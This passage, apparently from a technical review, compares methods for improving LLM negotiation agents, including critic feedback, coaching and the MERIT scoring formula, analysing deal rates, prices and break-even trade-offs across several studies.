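A lower estimate of the seller's cost makes $450 look like a worse deal, which gives the buyer a reason to keep bargaining. The prompt therefore instructs the buyer to assume the lowest realistic cost while avoiding a failed deal. But the buyer may then aim for a price the seller can't accept. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) lists a camera with these same prices and a true cost of $400. A buyer who guessed a cost of $300 and insisted on a score of 2.20 could pay no more than $393, so the seller would lose money.

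The buyer revises its cost estimate during the negotiation. In one example, it starts by assuming a cost of $300. When the seller lowers its price by $50, the buyer takes this as a sign of firmness and raises its estimate to $350. The buyer makes these calculations in a part of its message that the seller never sees.

The full prompt printed by Oh and colleagues contains the formula, some guidelines and the history of the current negotiation, but no transcripts or scores from earlier negotiations. They ran ten independent negotiations for each setting, so the buyer had nothing to carry from one to the next. In the 2025 version of the method, Oh and colleagues describe an agent that writes down its reasoning, scores it with the formula and uses the score to guide its next step. But the prompt they print for it has the same fixed formula, with no separate step for calculating a score and sending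 it back. The buyer seems to do the arithmetic itself, if it does it at all.

The formula may help mainly because it makes the buyer think about the seller's cost. When Oh and colleagues left out the formula and told buyers to estimate the seller's lowest price and consider how flexible the seller seemed, the buyers did about as well. If that explanation is right, a critic could get some of the same benefit by including an estimate of the opponent's limit in its advice.

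The formula also gives a large bonus for buying anything at all. With a single item, AR is always 1, so every deal starts with 1.10 points. Oh and colleagues count a breakdown as 0 in their evaluation. If the buyer in the example pays its full budget of $500, it gains nothing over walking away but scores 1.40 rather than 0. By the formula alone, even paying $550 scores 0.60, although a separate instruction forbids the buyer from going over its budget.

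### Choosing between the three methods

| | ICL-AIF (Fu and colleagues) | Coach (Yang and colleagues) | ICL-MF (Oh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | A critic running on the player's model | A model in the role of coach | Nobody; the player follows a fixed formula |
| What the adviser sees | The player's finished rounds and all earlier advice | The current conversation | No adviser; the player sees the current conversation and its own budget |
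| When the advice comes | After each round | Before each reply | At the start, in the prompt |
| What the player carries into the next round | Old transcripts, advice and acknowledgements | Nothing | Nothing, apart from the same formula |
| What the method aims for | A better price in the next round | A better price that the seller will accept | A high MERIT score |

Only ICL-AIF lets the player learn from its own past rounds, so it suits someone who can practise many times against a similar opponent. A coach makes more sense for a single negotiation. A formula needs the least computation and is the easiest to inspect, but it can't detect mistakes its designer didn't anticipate.

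The methods are also easy to combine. An ICL-AIF critic could receive the player's reservation price and a formula for its gain per round, and advise the player on raising that gain instead of getting a better price in the next round. If a seller held out for $18 and lost a $16 sale, the critic would then have a reason to tell it that it should have accepted $16. Fu and colleagues similarly suggest that future work could try to improve the overall gain over several rounds.

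## Which models improve, and in which role

Fu and colleagues tested their models in stages. Each model first played one round, and they read the transcript to see whether it could bargain. Models that could then played a second round with advice. Those that responded to the advice repeated that step 500 times, and those whose prices improved went on to the 200 five-round series. All of the models date from spring 2023, and later ones may behave quite differently.

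Cohere's command model dropped out first because it didn't seem to distinguish good prices from bad ones. As a seller, it accepted $8 after refusing $10, and as a buyer, it offered $15 and then raised its offer to $17 after the human seller had accepted. AI21's Jurassic-2 could play the game but didn't act on its critic's advice. It came down from $20 to $12 in its first reply and sold for $11. The critic told it to stress the balloon's unique qualities, create a sense of urgency and ask what the buyer needed, but in the next round it gave almost the same replies and sold for $11 again.

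### One round of advice to a seller

For three of the remaining models, Fu and colleagues compared the AI critic's advice with tips written by people. The figures are deal prices against the usual gpt-3.5-turbo buyer.

| Seller | Before advice | After the AI critic's advice | After three random human tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | $16.26 | $17.03 (+0.77) | $16.83 (+0.57) |
| claude-instant-v1.0 | $14.74 | $15.98 (+1.24) | $16.33 (+1.59) |
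| claude-v1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 (+1.58) | $16.89 (+1.49) |

The human tips were drawn at random from Fu and colleagues' list of ten, so they took no account of the first round. The researchers acknowledge that this is a weak baseline for human advice, but writing three new suggestions for each of 1,500 runs would have been impractical. The AI critic therefore did about as well as generic tips. We don't know how it would compare with an experienced negotiator who had read the transcript.

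Fu and colleagues give no margins of error. If individual deal prices had a standard deviation of about $2, which is a guess, the difference between two averages of 500 rounds would have a standard error of about 13 cents. On that assumption, chance can't explain any of the gains in the table, and it can't easily explain why claude-instant did 35 cents better with the human tips than with its own critic. For the other two models, the results with the two kinds of advice differed by 20 cents and 9 cents, which could well be noise.

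The random tips came from the same list for every player, so they also help to separate poor advice from a player's inability to use it. With those tips, gpt-3.5-turbo still gained about a dollar less than either Claude model, which suggests that its critic is probably not the problem. The critic does look like part of the problem for claude-instant.

Another reason for gpt-3.5-turbo's small gain is that it started at the highest price and had the least room to improve. The critic's advice closed 21% of the distance between its starting price and $20, compared with 24% for claude-instant and 34% for claude-v1.3. After the advice, gpt-3.5-turbo and claude-v1.3 sold at almost the same price, although claude-v1.3 had gained much more.

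### Why did the weaker buyers gain so little?

A single step of advice from the critic helped weaker buyers much less than stronger ones. The average price fell by only $0.2 with claude-instant as the buyer and $0.5 with gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with $1.2 with claude-v1.3 and $3.0 with GPT-4. Fu and colleagues describe the weaker buyers as not improving, although an average drop of $0.5 over 500 rounds is probably more than chance.

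The reported gains for the weaker sellers are inconsistent. The caption to a chart of the price distributions gives them as $1.0 and $1.7, while the table of seller prices gives $0.77 and $1.24. The caption doesn't make clear which gain belongs to which model, but the figures don't match either way. Perhaps they come from separate sets of runs, though even in the closer pairing one gain differs by 46 cents, which is a lot for chance alone. In both sets of figures, the weaker models gained more as sellers than as buyers.

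The advice helped the seller more than the buyer, even though the buyer had more room to improve. When gpt-3.5-turbo bargained with itself and neither side had advice, the average price was $16.26. The buyer could therefore have pushed the price down by another $6.26 before reaching the scripted $10, while the seller could have raised it by only $3.74 before reaching $20.

Sellers may have more to talk about than buyers. A critic can tell a seller to describe the balloon's materials or rarity, and the seller can make up the details. A buyer can do little except express reluctance and perhaps make up a shop that sells the balloon for less.

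Weaker models may also concede as soon as the other side resists. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model, not yet trained in negotiation, that played a buyer with a target of $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209 and eventually paid $275. Advice on what to say would do little for such a buyer unless it also stopped the buyer from conceding. However, the model conceded quickly in several kinds of negotiation, so conceding quickly explains the gap between weak and strong models better than the gap between buyers and sellers.

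The opponent could also be why sellers improve more than buyers. If gpt-3.5-turbo concedes more as a buyer than as a seller, any seller facing it will look easier to improve. Its average price of $16.26 against itself, above the even split of $15, suggests this may be the case. With only one opponent model, there is no way to tell whether buyers are hard to improve in general or only against gpt-3.5-turbo.

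The seller also names the first price in the balloon game, which can affect the final price. In camera sales run by Oh and colleagues, a gemini-1.5-pro buyer paid an average of $445 when the seller opened at $550 and $432 when the seller opened at $520. When the buyer made the first offer, it paid $423. But making the first offer didn't help gemini-1.5-flash, which paid slightly more when it did so. The seller's opening price might explain why balloon prices started above $15, but it doesn't obviously explain why advice then moved them so little.

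In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player went second in both roles. In the main method, the player drafts several messages, a separate model imitates the opponent and plays out the rest of the negotiation after each one, and the player sends the message with the best simulated result. The paper also tested turning on the models' built-in reasoning. The table shows how much each change added to the player's reward against a Gemini 2.5 Flash opponent.

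| Player | Change | Gain as buyer | Gain as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning turned on | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Simulated opponent | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 | Reasoning turned on | −0.4 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 | Simulated opponent | +10.0 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | Simulated opponent | +4.8 | +14.7 |

These figures are averages over ten runs, with margins of roughly 1 to 3 points. Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 gained much more as sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained about the same in both roles from the simulated opponent. This somewhat resembles the 2023 split between weak and strong models, though no critic was involved here. The seller's first offer can't be the cause this time, but the table omits starting levels, so Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 may just have started out as especially bad sellers.

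Buyers can use written advice if it arrives in time. Yang and colleagues tested a coach they call ICL-AIF, which advises the buyer before each reply. With it, buyers succeeded in 32.5% of negotiations with simulated sellers, up from 18.5% with an ordinary prompt. Their price score rose from 0.154 to 0.231, the highest of the eight methods compared. In a study with five human participants, the success rate rose from 28.3% to 45%. Perhaps a weak buyer needs a reminder when it is about to concede, and advice from the previous round comes too early to help.

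### Five rounds of advice

When Fu and colleagues extended the loop to five rounds, all four remaining models raised their selling price at least once, although their deal rates fell. The paper's statements about which models kept improving after that are hard to reconcile with each other.

| Where in the paper | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Introduction | gpt-3.5-turbo, claude-v1.3 and GPT-4 keep improving over multiple rounds; claude-instant improves for one round at most |
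| Description of the game | Only GPT-4 improves over five rounds; the others may level off after about three |
| Results for buyers | GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo keep improving; claude-v1.3 levels off after three rounds; claude-instant doesn't improve |

If "multiple rounds" can mean two or three, claude-v1.3 fits all three descriptions, which resolves part of the conflict. It is still unclear whether gpt-3.5-turbo levelled off. The safest summary is that claude-instant stopped improving first and GPT-4 kept improving longest, with the other two somewhere between.

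The measurements may be too noisy to show much more than that. With 200 series, and the same guess of $2 for the standard deviation, the difference between the average prices in two rounds has a standard error of about 20 cents. A further improvement of 30 cents in round four could easily be mistaken for a plateau, or the reverse. Comparing rounds within the same series might reduce the noise, but breakdowns would leave fewer pairs to compare.

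A single piece of advice moved the gpt-3.5-turbo buyer's price by 50 cents at most, yet the buyer reportedly kept improving over five rounds. Small gains may have added up, or the model may have needed several old transcripts before it could use the advice. Rounds heading for the worst prices may also have increasingly ended without a deal and so dropped out of the average.

Replies grew longer over the rounds, and claude-v1.3's were longer than GPT-4's. GPT-4 still got better prices and closed more deals, so Fu and colleagues conclude that its wording was more strategic. That may be right, but GPT-4 could have got the same results just by making better offers, with its wording having no effect.

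### Newer buyers with a scoring formula

The best results with models from late 2025 come from ICL-MF, a method from Oh and colleagues that gives the buyer a scoring formula but no critic. They compared it with ReAct, a prompt that has the buyer write down its reasoning before it speaks. The seller was always DeepSeek-v3.2, and each model played the buyer in 450 negotiations over a single product and 360 with several products to choose from. The scores below are averages out of 3, counting negotiations that broke down as zero.

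| Buyer | One product, ReAct | One product, ICL-MF | Several products, ReAct | Several products, ICL-MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.849 | 2.027 | 1.950 | 2.095 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 1.675 | 1.875 | 1.628 | 1.872 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.457 | 1.778 | 1.560 | 1.890 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.870 | 1.995 | 1.856 | 2.035 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.318 | 1.391 | 1.268 | 1.431 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.325 | 1.413 | 0.986 | 1.410 |

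Every buyer scored higher with the MERIT formula. The buyers were told to maximise MERIT and then graded on it, so they may have scored higher without bargaining better in any other sense.

With one product, this is less of a problem than it sounds. The scenario sets the budget, the seller's cost and the opening ask, and the item is always the one the buyer wanted. The score for a deal then depends only on the price, so the average can rise only if the buyer pays less or closes more deals. For a camera with a budget of $500, a cost of $400 and an opening ask of $550, every $10 off the price adds

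1.0139 × 10/100 + 0.8812 × 10/150 ≈ 0.16.

GPT-5.1's gain of 0.178 would be worth about $11 on that camera, or 11% of the $100 surplus. If we treat the scripted $10 and $20 as the reservation prices in the balloon game, sellers gained between 8% and 16% of the surplus from the critic's advice. The two methods may have effects of similar size, though the games, models and roles all differ.

Oh and colleagues also report raw prices for three of the buyers in the single-product negotiations. A buyer's profit is the budget minus the price, or zero if there was no deal, so it is like the gain per round, but in dollars.

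| Buyer | Prompt | Deal rate | Deal price | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | ReAct | 99.6% | $278.6 | $22.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | ICL-MF | 99.1% | $270.1 | $30.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | ReAct | 100% | $286.7 | $14.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | ICL-MF | 99.8% | $276.9 | $24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReAct | 99.8% | $295.0 | $6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ICL-MF | 99.8% | $281.5 | $19.6 |

Prices fell by 3% to 5% while deal rates hardly changed, so the lower average prices don't come from losing the expensive deals. In each row the price and the profit add up to about $301, which must be close to the average budget. Under ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was paying almost all of it, which left a lot of room for improvement. The formula more than tripled Claude's profit, but Claude still did worse than GPT-5.1 did without the formula.

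The results with several products are harder to check because the paper gives no raw prices for them. The largest gain in the whole comparison is gpt-oss-20b's rise from 0.986 to 1.410, but its deal rate also rose, from 65.3% to 86.6%. Dividing each score by the deal rate gives an average of 1.51 per deal before and 1.63 after, so about three-quarters of the gain came from closing more deals and the rest from better ones. Since a buyer earns 1.10 MERIT points for getting the item it wanted at any price, this gain is a much weaker sign of skill than the single-product results.

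Older models showed a similar pattern against a gemini-1.5-pro seller. With one product, the formula raised gemini-1.5-pro's score as a buyer from 1.354 to 1.841. Most of that increase came from closing more deals, as its deal rate rose from 76% to 99.8%. The newer buyers in the raw-price table were already closing nearly every deal, so they could gain only by paying less.

### Do stronger models gain more?

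Oh and colleagues report that more capable models do better with ICL-MF. This is broadly true of the final scores but not of the gains. With one product, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.321, GPT-5.1 gained 0.178 and gpt-oss-120b gained 0.073. With several products, gpt-oss-20b, the smallest of the open models, gained the most.

A model's score without help is a poor predictor of its score with help. In the older group, gpt-3.5-turbo outscored GPT-4o under ReAct, 1.248 to 1.127, but GPT-4o outscored it with the formula, 1.662 to 1.510. Likewise, claude-v1.3 began the balloon game as a worse seller than gpt-3.5-turbo but caught up after one piece of advice. It is therefore better to choose a model for a critic loop by testing it with advice.

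Extra reasoning helped some models as well. Turning on GPT-5.1's reasoning mode raised its single-product score under ReAct from 1.849 to 1.999, nearly as much as the formula did. Adding the formula to reasoning raised the score to 2.127. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained nothing from reasoning alone but improved with both. A builder who turns on reasoning and adds a critic at the same time won't know which one helped.

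In one test, Oh and colleagues replaced the formula with instructions to think about the seller. The instructions didn't mention MERIT, though Gemini wrote them after reading transcripts of buyers that had used the formula. This test makes it less likely that the gains are just a product of the grading.

| Buyer | Products | ReAct | ReAct with the written instructions | ICL-MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
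| GPT-4o | One | 1.120 | 1.636 | 1.606 |
| GPT-4o | Several | 1.045 | 1.572 | 1.563 |
| gemini-1.5-pro | One | 1.708 | 1.832 | 1.760 |
| gemini-1.5-pro | Several | 1.638 | 1.774 | 1.768 |

The buyers with the written instructions scored slightly higher than those with the formula in all four cases. The experimenters also counted the sentences in a GPT-4o buyer's private reasoning that referred to the seller's costs, profits or likely moves. The formula raised this count from 1 of 48 sentences to 21 of 82 across ten negotiations, so it does seem to direct the buyer's attention to the seller.

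This experiment is also the closest Oh and colleagues come to using a critic, since one model read transcripts and wrote advice for another. But Gemini wrote the advice only once, and every buyer got the same text instead of new advice after each round. A good set of general instructions may be a cheaper first step for builders, and a critic should be used only if it gets better results than those instructions.

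ICL-MF doesn't always score highest, even on its own measure. With one product, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher with a fixed schedule of price offers, although they lost far more deals. The experiments cover only buyers, so they can't show whether sellers would gain more from the same kind of help.

### No rerun with current models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the critic loop round by round with models from 2025 or 2026 and reported how much each one improved. Builders therefore can't use the 2023 ranking to choose a current model. Even the general pattern, that weaker models stop improving sooner, is based on four models from two companies.

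Liu and colleagues reused Fu and colleagues' critic prompt with Gemini 2.5 Flash before each new round, but only to compare the critic-advised model with their own method, which consistently beat it. They don't report how the critic-advised model compared with the same model without a critic, so the advice may have helped a good deal or not at all.

Bergemann and colleagues argue that a model's own strategic reasoning limits how much it can gain from prompt-based methods, including this one. They make this claim in a survey of earlier work and don't test it. The claim seems right in extreme cases, such as the Cohere buyer that raised an offer the seller had already accepted, but it doesn't imply that a small model can gain only a little.

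In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the win rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by then, from 31.3% to 54.9% in one negotiation game and from 32.2% to 52.4% in another. Their method starts with eight versions of the prompt and plays 50 games with each. The model then reviews a sample of the finished games and writes lessons into a shared memory. The program keeps the prompts that won most reliably, replaces the rest with new versions, some based on the lessons, and repeats the process for five generations.

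A win rate doesn't show how much of the surplus a player got, so these numbers aren't comparable with balloon prices. They do suggest that a fairly weak model can benefit from written lessons if the lessons are filtered. Xie and colleagues remove lessons that contradict each other and drop prompts that lose, while the original critic loop keeps every suggestion. But Xie and colleagues also used 2,000 practice games for each task, compared with the four advised rounds in a balloon series, so filtering may not fully explain the improvement.

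A rerun should also test why a model fails to improve. Zhang and colleagues use a programmed opponent in a useful way to study this, comparing a player that must infer the opponent's hidden traits with one given the correct probabilities and one told the traits. A builder could similarly have the critic tell the player the opponent's exact reservation price. If the player still settles far from that price, better advice is unlikely to help it.

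## How often deals break down and whether the better price pays for it

When Fu and colleagues ran the critic loop for five rounds, sellers' prices went up but their deal rates kept falling. For buyers, too, better prices came with a higher risk of no deal. GPT-4 balanced price and deal rate best, with the best prices over several rounds and a higher deal rate.

The paper plots the deal rates on a chart without stating the numbers, so it is clear that the rates fall but not by how much. The front page of Fu's code repository doesn't give the rates either, but it lists a folder of experiments and another of plotting notebooks, which would be the first places to look for the underlying results.

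As a buyer, GPT-4 got lower prices than gpt-3.5-turbo and closed more deals. It therefore gained more per round, whatever the size of those differences, as long as the balloon was worth the price. But to tell whether advice left a model better off than before, we need to know how many lost deals a better price makes up for.

### The break-even deal rate

Suppose a balloon cost a seller $10, and the seller closes 90% of its rounds at an average of $16. It gains $6 on each deal, or $5.40 per round. If a critic's advice raises the price to $18, the seller gains $8 on each deal, so the advice pays only if at least 67.5% of rounds still close. The general rule is

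break-even deal rate = old deal rate × (old price − cost) / (new price − cost).

For a buyer, the brackets become budget minus old price and budget minus new price. (These numbers are made up for illustration, as are those in the later examples that name no model.)

A seller breaks even on a higher price when the share of deals it loses equals the price increase divided by the new gain per deal. In the example, that share is $2 out of $8, or a quarter. Each extra dollar makes up for fewer lost deals as the price rises. With a cost of $10, going from $12 to $13 makes up for losing a third of the deals, but going from $18 to $19 makes up for losing only a ninth.

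The table below applies this to the prices Fu and colleagues reported before and after one piece of AI advice. It shows the largest share of deals each seller could lose without being worse off, for three possible costs of the balloon.

| Seller | Deal price | Cost $0 | Cost $10 | Cost $14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | $16.26 → $17.03 | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| claude-instant-v1.0 | $14.74 → $15.98 | 8% | 21% | 63% |
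| claude-v1.3 | $15.40 → $16.98 | 9% | 23% | 53% |

Fu and colleagues don't mention a cost when they describe the game, so no single column is the right one. For example, if claude-v1.3 lost 15% of its deals, the advice helped a seller who had paid $10 for the balloon but hurt one who had got it for free and had no other use for it.

The rule also suggests that a loop can run for too long. Here is an imaginary seller with a cost of $10 whose price rises more slowly each round while its deal rate keeps falling:

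| Round | Deal rate | Deal price | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no advice) | 95% | $15.00 | $4.75 |
| 2 | 88% | $16.50 | $5.72 |
| 3 | 82% | $17.00 | $5.74 |
| 4 | 76% | $17.30 | $5.55 |
| 5 | 70% | $17.50 | $5.25 |

The prompt from round two or three gains the seller about 50 cents more per round than the prompt from round five, even though round five has the highest price. A builder should calculate the gain after every round, keep the prompt with the highest gain, and then test it on new rounds, since the best of five noisy results is likely to be partly luck.

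A seller can earn more on average by losing some deals. Suppose a seller with a cost of $10 can name only one price, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from $10 to $20. At price p, the seller's average gain is (p − 10) × (20 − p)/10, which is highest at $15, where half of the buyers refuse. At $11, the seller would make a sale 90% of the time but gain an average of only $0.90 per round, compared with $2.50 at $15.

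Haggling can save some of those lost deals, but probably not all. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite on trade between two people with private reservation prices. Broadly, if it's uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary trading rules can guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through without an outside subsidy.

### A higher average without higher prices

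The break-even rule uses the average deal price, which can rise without any buyer paying more if the seller stops accepting its cheapest deals. To estimate how much of the increase in balloon prices this could explain, we assume that prices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2, which is again a guess. Losing the cheapest tenth of deals would then raise the average by about $0.39, the cheapest fifth by $0.70, and the cheapest half by $1.60.

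Losing a little over a fifth of its deals could account for gpt-3.5-turbo's entire $0.77 price increase, if those deals were the cheapest ones. For claude-v1.3, a $1.58 increase would require losing about half of its deals. That seems like a lot after a single piece of advice, so at least some buyers probably paid claude-v1.3 more.

A builder with the full results can check whether buyers are paying more by counting the expensive deals. If a seller closed 60 of 200 rounds at $17 or more before the advice and 90 of 200 afterwards, some buyers must be paying more, because refusing cheap deals can't create new expensive ones. The percentage of completed deals at $17 or more won't work for this check, since it also rises when the cheap deals disappear.

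At a deal rate of about 70%, each set of 200 rounds has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a drop of less than about 9 points between two sets could be due to chance. The steady fall that Fu and colleagues found over five rounds is therefore more convincing than any single drop would be.

The gain per round is even harder to measure. If a seller with a cost of $10 goes from closing 90% of rounds at $16 to closing 70% at $17, its average gain per round falls by 50 cents, from $5.40 to $4.90. With 200 rounds before the change and 200 after, the margin of error on that difference is about 62 cents. Detecting such a loss four times out of five would take roughly 600 rounds before and 600 after.

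### Models that get better terms and close more deals

A tougher bargainer doesn't always lose more deals. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each pairing bargained over the same 600 listings. The results below cover the 400 listings with a surplus to divide and are averaged over opponents. The share covers completed deals only, and the gain is per round.

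| Model | Buyer: share | Buyer: deal rate | Buyer: gain | Seller: share | Seller: deal rate | Seller: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 0.463 | 77.0% | 95.6% | 0.736 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 0.434 | 72.6% | 91.7% | 0.666 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 0.321 | 57.7% | 95.2% | 0.549 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 0.331 | 49.6% | about 92% | 0.457 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 0.210 | 57.6% | 94.9% | 0.547 |

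OpenAI's o3 had the highest share and the highest deal rate in both roles, although its lead over GPT-4.1 in deal rate as a seller is small and could be due to chance. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest share and deal rate among buyers. It conceded the fastest but also gave up the soonest, so conceding quickly didn't help it close deals.

Some of the trade-off between price and deal rate remained. As a seller, Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded slowly, took the second-largest share and had the lowest deal rate. Its larger share still made up for the lost deals, since it would have matched GPT-4.1's gain even if it had closed only 76% of its negotiations.

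The way o3 sold helps explain why it did well on both measures. It opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin at each step, the most of any seller. With a cost of $10, a seller like this would ask for $30.40, then $19.18, then $14.13. A seller that opened at $20 and gave up 43% each time, roughly like Gemini-2.5-Pro, would ask for $20, then $15.70, then $13.25. The first seller makes larger concessions but still asks for more at all three steps.

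In the balloon game, the seller can't open with a higher price because the script fixes the first price at $20. The seller can hold out only by making smaller concessions or refusing to go below a certain price, and these tactics seem more likely to end in a breakdown.

The tournament also compares different models, whereas a critic changes the behaviour of a single model. o3 may be better at judging when a buyer is about to leave, and a weaker model that copied its opening price might lose the sale. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a study of a large competition between AI negotiators, comes closer to testing the effect of instructions. It found that prompts emphasising dominance mainly helped negotiators claim more value in the deals they reached, with no significant effect on other outcomes.

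Bergemann and colleagues also have a before-and-after comparison, though it uses training in place of a critic. They trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, and tested them against GPT-4.1. The results went in opposite directions:

- As a seller, the larger model's deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Its share per deal had been 39.4%, and the trained sellers' shares ranged from 51% to 68% across price levels. Even at 68%, its gain per round would have dropped from 0.38 to 0.34.
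- As a buyer, the smaller model improved on both measures. Its deal rate rose from 53.5% to 69.8% and its share per deal from 22.4% to 40.8%, so its gain per round more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.28.

Better terms therefore don't have to mean fewer deals, even when a model is compared with itself. Oh and colleagues' scoring formula also lowered several buyers' prices, and those buyers still closed nearly every deal.

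### More deals on worse terms

The coach tested by Yang and colleagues raised both the deal rate and the price score of its GPT-3.5 buyers, but this doesn't mean that they got better prices. The score for a deal is

(deal price − seller's target) / (buyer's target − seller's target),

which is 0 if the buyer pays the seller's target price and 1 if it pays its own. A failed negotiation also scores 0. The average can therefore rise just because the buyer closes more deals. Dividing it by the deal rate gives the score per deal:

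| Sellers | Buyer | Deal rate | Average score | Score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Without coach | 18.5% | 0.154 | 0.83 |
| Simulated | With coach | 32.5% | 0.231 | 0.71 |
| People | Without coach | 28.3% | 0.285 | 1.01 |
| People | With coach | 45.0% | 0.348 | 0.77 |

The average deal got worse for the buyer in both tests, so the whole improvement came from closing more deals. Without the coach, buyers negotiating with people paid about their target price on average when they closed a deal. They seem to have closed few deals unless the seller gave them roughly the price they wanted.

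The coach may not have made any particular deal worse. With simulated sellers, it raised the number of deals from 37 to 65 out of 200. If the terms of the original 37 stayed the same, the 28 additional deals scored about 0.55 on average, which is worse than the original deals but much better than no deal. This is the same selection effect as before, except that here the average terms look worse because the buyer reached deals in some difficult negotiations that would otherwise have failed.

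The rise with simulated sellers is too large to be due to chance. The human result is less certain because it compares 17 deals in one set of 60 conversations with 27 in another, all with the same five people.

A higher deal rate does not always mean a better result. In the same comparison, GDP-Zero, which plans each reply by searching through possible continuations of the conversation, closed 49.5% of its negotiations with simulated sellers, compared with 18.5% for the uncoached buyer. But its average score was 0.125, lower than the uncoached buyer's.

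### Why does advice cost deals in some settings but not others?

How a player's deal rate changes probably depends partly on how many deals it closes to begin with. The larger Qwen3 seller was already closing almost every deal, so its deal rate could fall but hardly rise. The smaller Qwen3 buyer and Yang and colleagues' buyer were losing many deals they could have made, so help with basic bargaining could raise both their deal rates and their gains.

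The coach's results for different kinds of seller fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues gave each simulated seller one of five main personality traits, with 40 sellers per trait. With coaching, the number of deals rose from 1 to 12 among conscientious sellers and by the same amount among neurotic ones. Agreeable sellers had already made 18 deals with the uncoached buyer, and they made 14 with the coached one, a drop that could easily be chance.

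An older paper, *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (2024), supports the same conclusion. When a program chose the buyer's offers and a language model only put them into words, deal rates rose from 26.67% to 88.88% and profits rose tenfold. If that profit is an average over all negotiations, the buyers also made about three times as much per deal.

Timing may also matter, since only a coach can step in when a negotiation is about to fail. A critic that reviews a $16 sale in order to improve the price would probably not warn the player about a breakdown that hasn't happened yet. But neither Fu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice using the same players and opponents, so this explanation is untested.

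The opponent's patience determines how risky it is to hold out. In the benchmark built by Zhang and colleagues, the programmed opponent walks away only after several exchanges, and only if the player's latest offer is worse than its own reservation price. A firm player whose offers stay within that limit can lose a deal only by running out of time. GLM-5.1, for example, took a slightly larger share per deal than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.721 against 0.699) but closed fewer deals (95.1% against 99.3%). Their overall gains, 0.686 and 0.694, were too close to say which did better. A human buyer who felt insulted by an offer might leave much sooner, and the same firmness would then lose more deals.

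Holding out against a patient opponent can still be expensive if time costs money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts ended in agreement. But the models took an average of 2.98 exchanges to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and each exchange reduced the deal's value. Delay used up between 21% and 34% of the available surplus, a loss that the deal rate doesn't measure.

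The prompts in that study told both models how quickly each side's payoff would shrink, and these figures explained 90% of the variation in how they divided the surplus, out of the factors that Liang and Xu varied. This matches the classic theory of bargaining by alternating offers, set out by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982. If each delay multiplies the seller's payoff by x and the buyer's by y, a seller who makes the first offer gets a share of

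(1 − y) / (1 − xy).

When the buyer and seller each lose 10% per exchange, the seller gets 53%. When the buyer loses 20% and the seller still loses 10%, the seller gets 71%. In both cases the theory predicts an immediate deal, because each side knows how patient the other is. A seller can therefore get a better price without losing any deals if the buyer knows that the seller loses little by waiting. In the balloon game, a buyer can't know this, so it may take a firm refusal as final and leave.

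How often deals break down also depends on the opponent's behaviour. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports 1,080 trials in which language models bargained as drivers. The models reached agreement in 69.4% of trials, and generally less often when both had aggressive goals. Conflict escalated in all 330 breakdowns but in only 2.7% of the agreements. Some of this is almost true by definition, since a failed negotiation is likely to look like an escalating one. Still, it gives a reason to expect more breakdowns if both sides have critics that encourage holding out. Only one side has a critic in Fu and colleagues' loop, so their deal rates may overstate how often deals would close in a market where everyone uses this method.

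The player's penalty for a failed deal may be the easiest of these factors for a builder to change. Fu and colleagues' critic aims only for a better price, but Liu and colleagues list the earlier deal prices and rewards in the player's prompt before each new negotiation. A player that sees a high price followed by a poor reward for a failed deal has some reason to compromise.

Too much pressure to close deals also causes problems. After the imitation stage, Bergemann and colleagues trained their Qwen3 models further with rewards. The outcome part of the reward was the model's share of the surplus if it closed a profitable deal, and zero if it walked away or accepted a losing deal. The larger seller's deal rate recovered to 99.0%, with a 40.2% share of the surplus. The smaller buyer's share fell back from 40.8% to 20.4%, so it would have gained less than before the reward training even if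 it had closed every deal.

The smaller model also became worse at refusing bad sales. In negotiations against GPT-4.1 with no surplus, the imitation stage had cut how often it sold at a loss from 4% to 0.5%, but the reward stage brought the rate back to 4%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest explicitly penalizing such deals, so that walking away scores better than selling at a loss.

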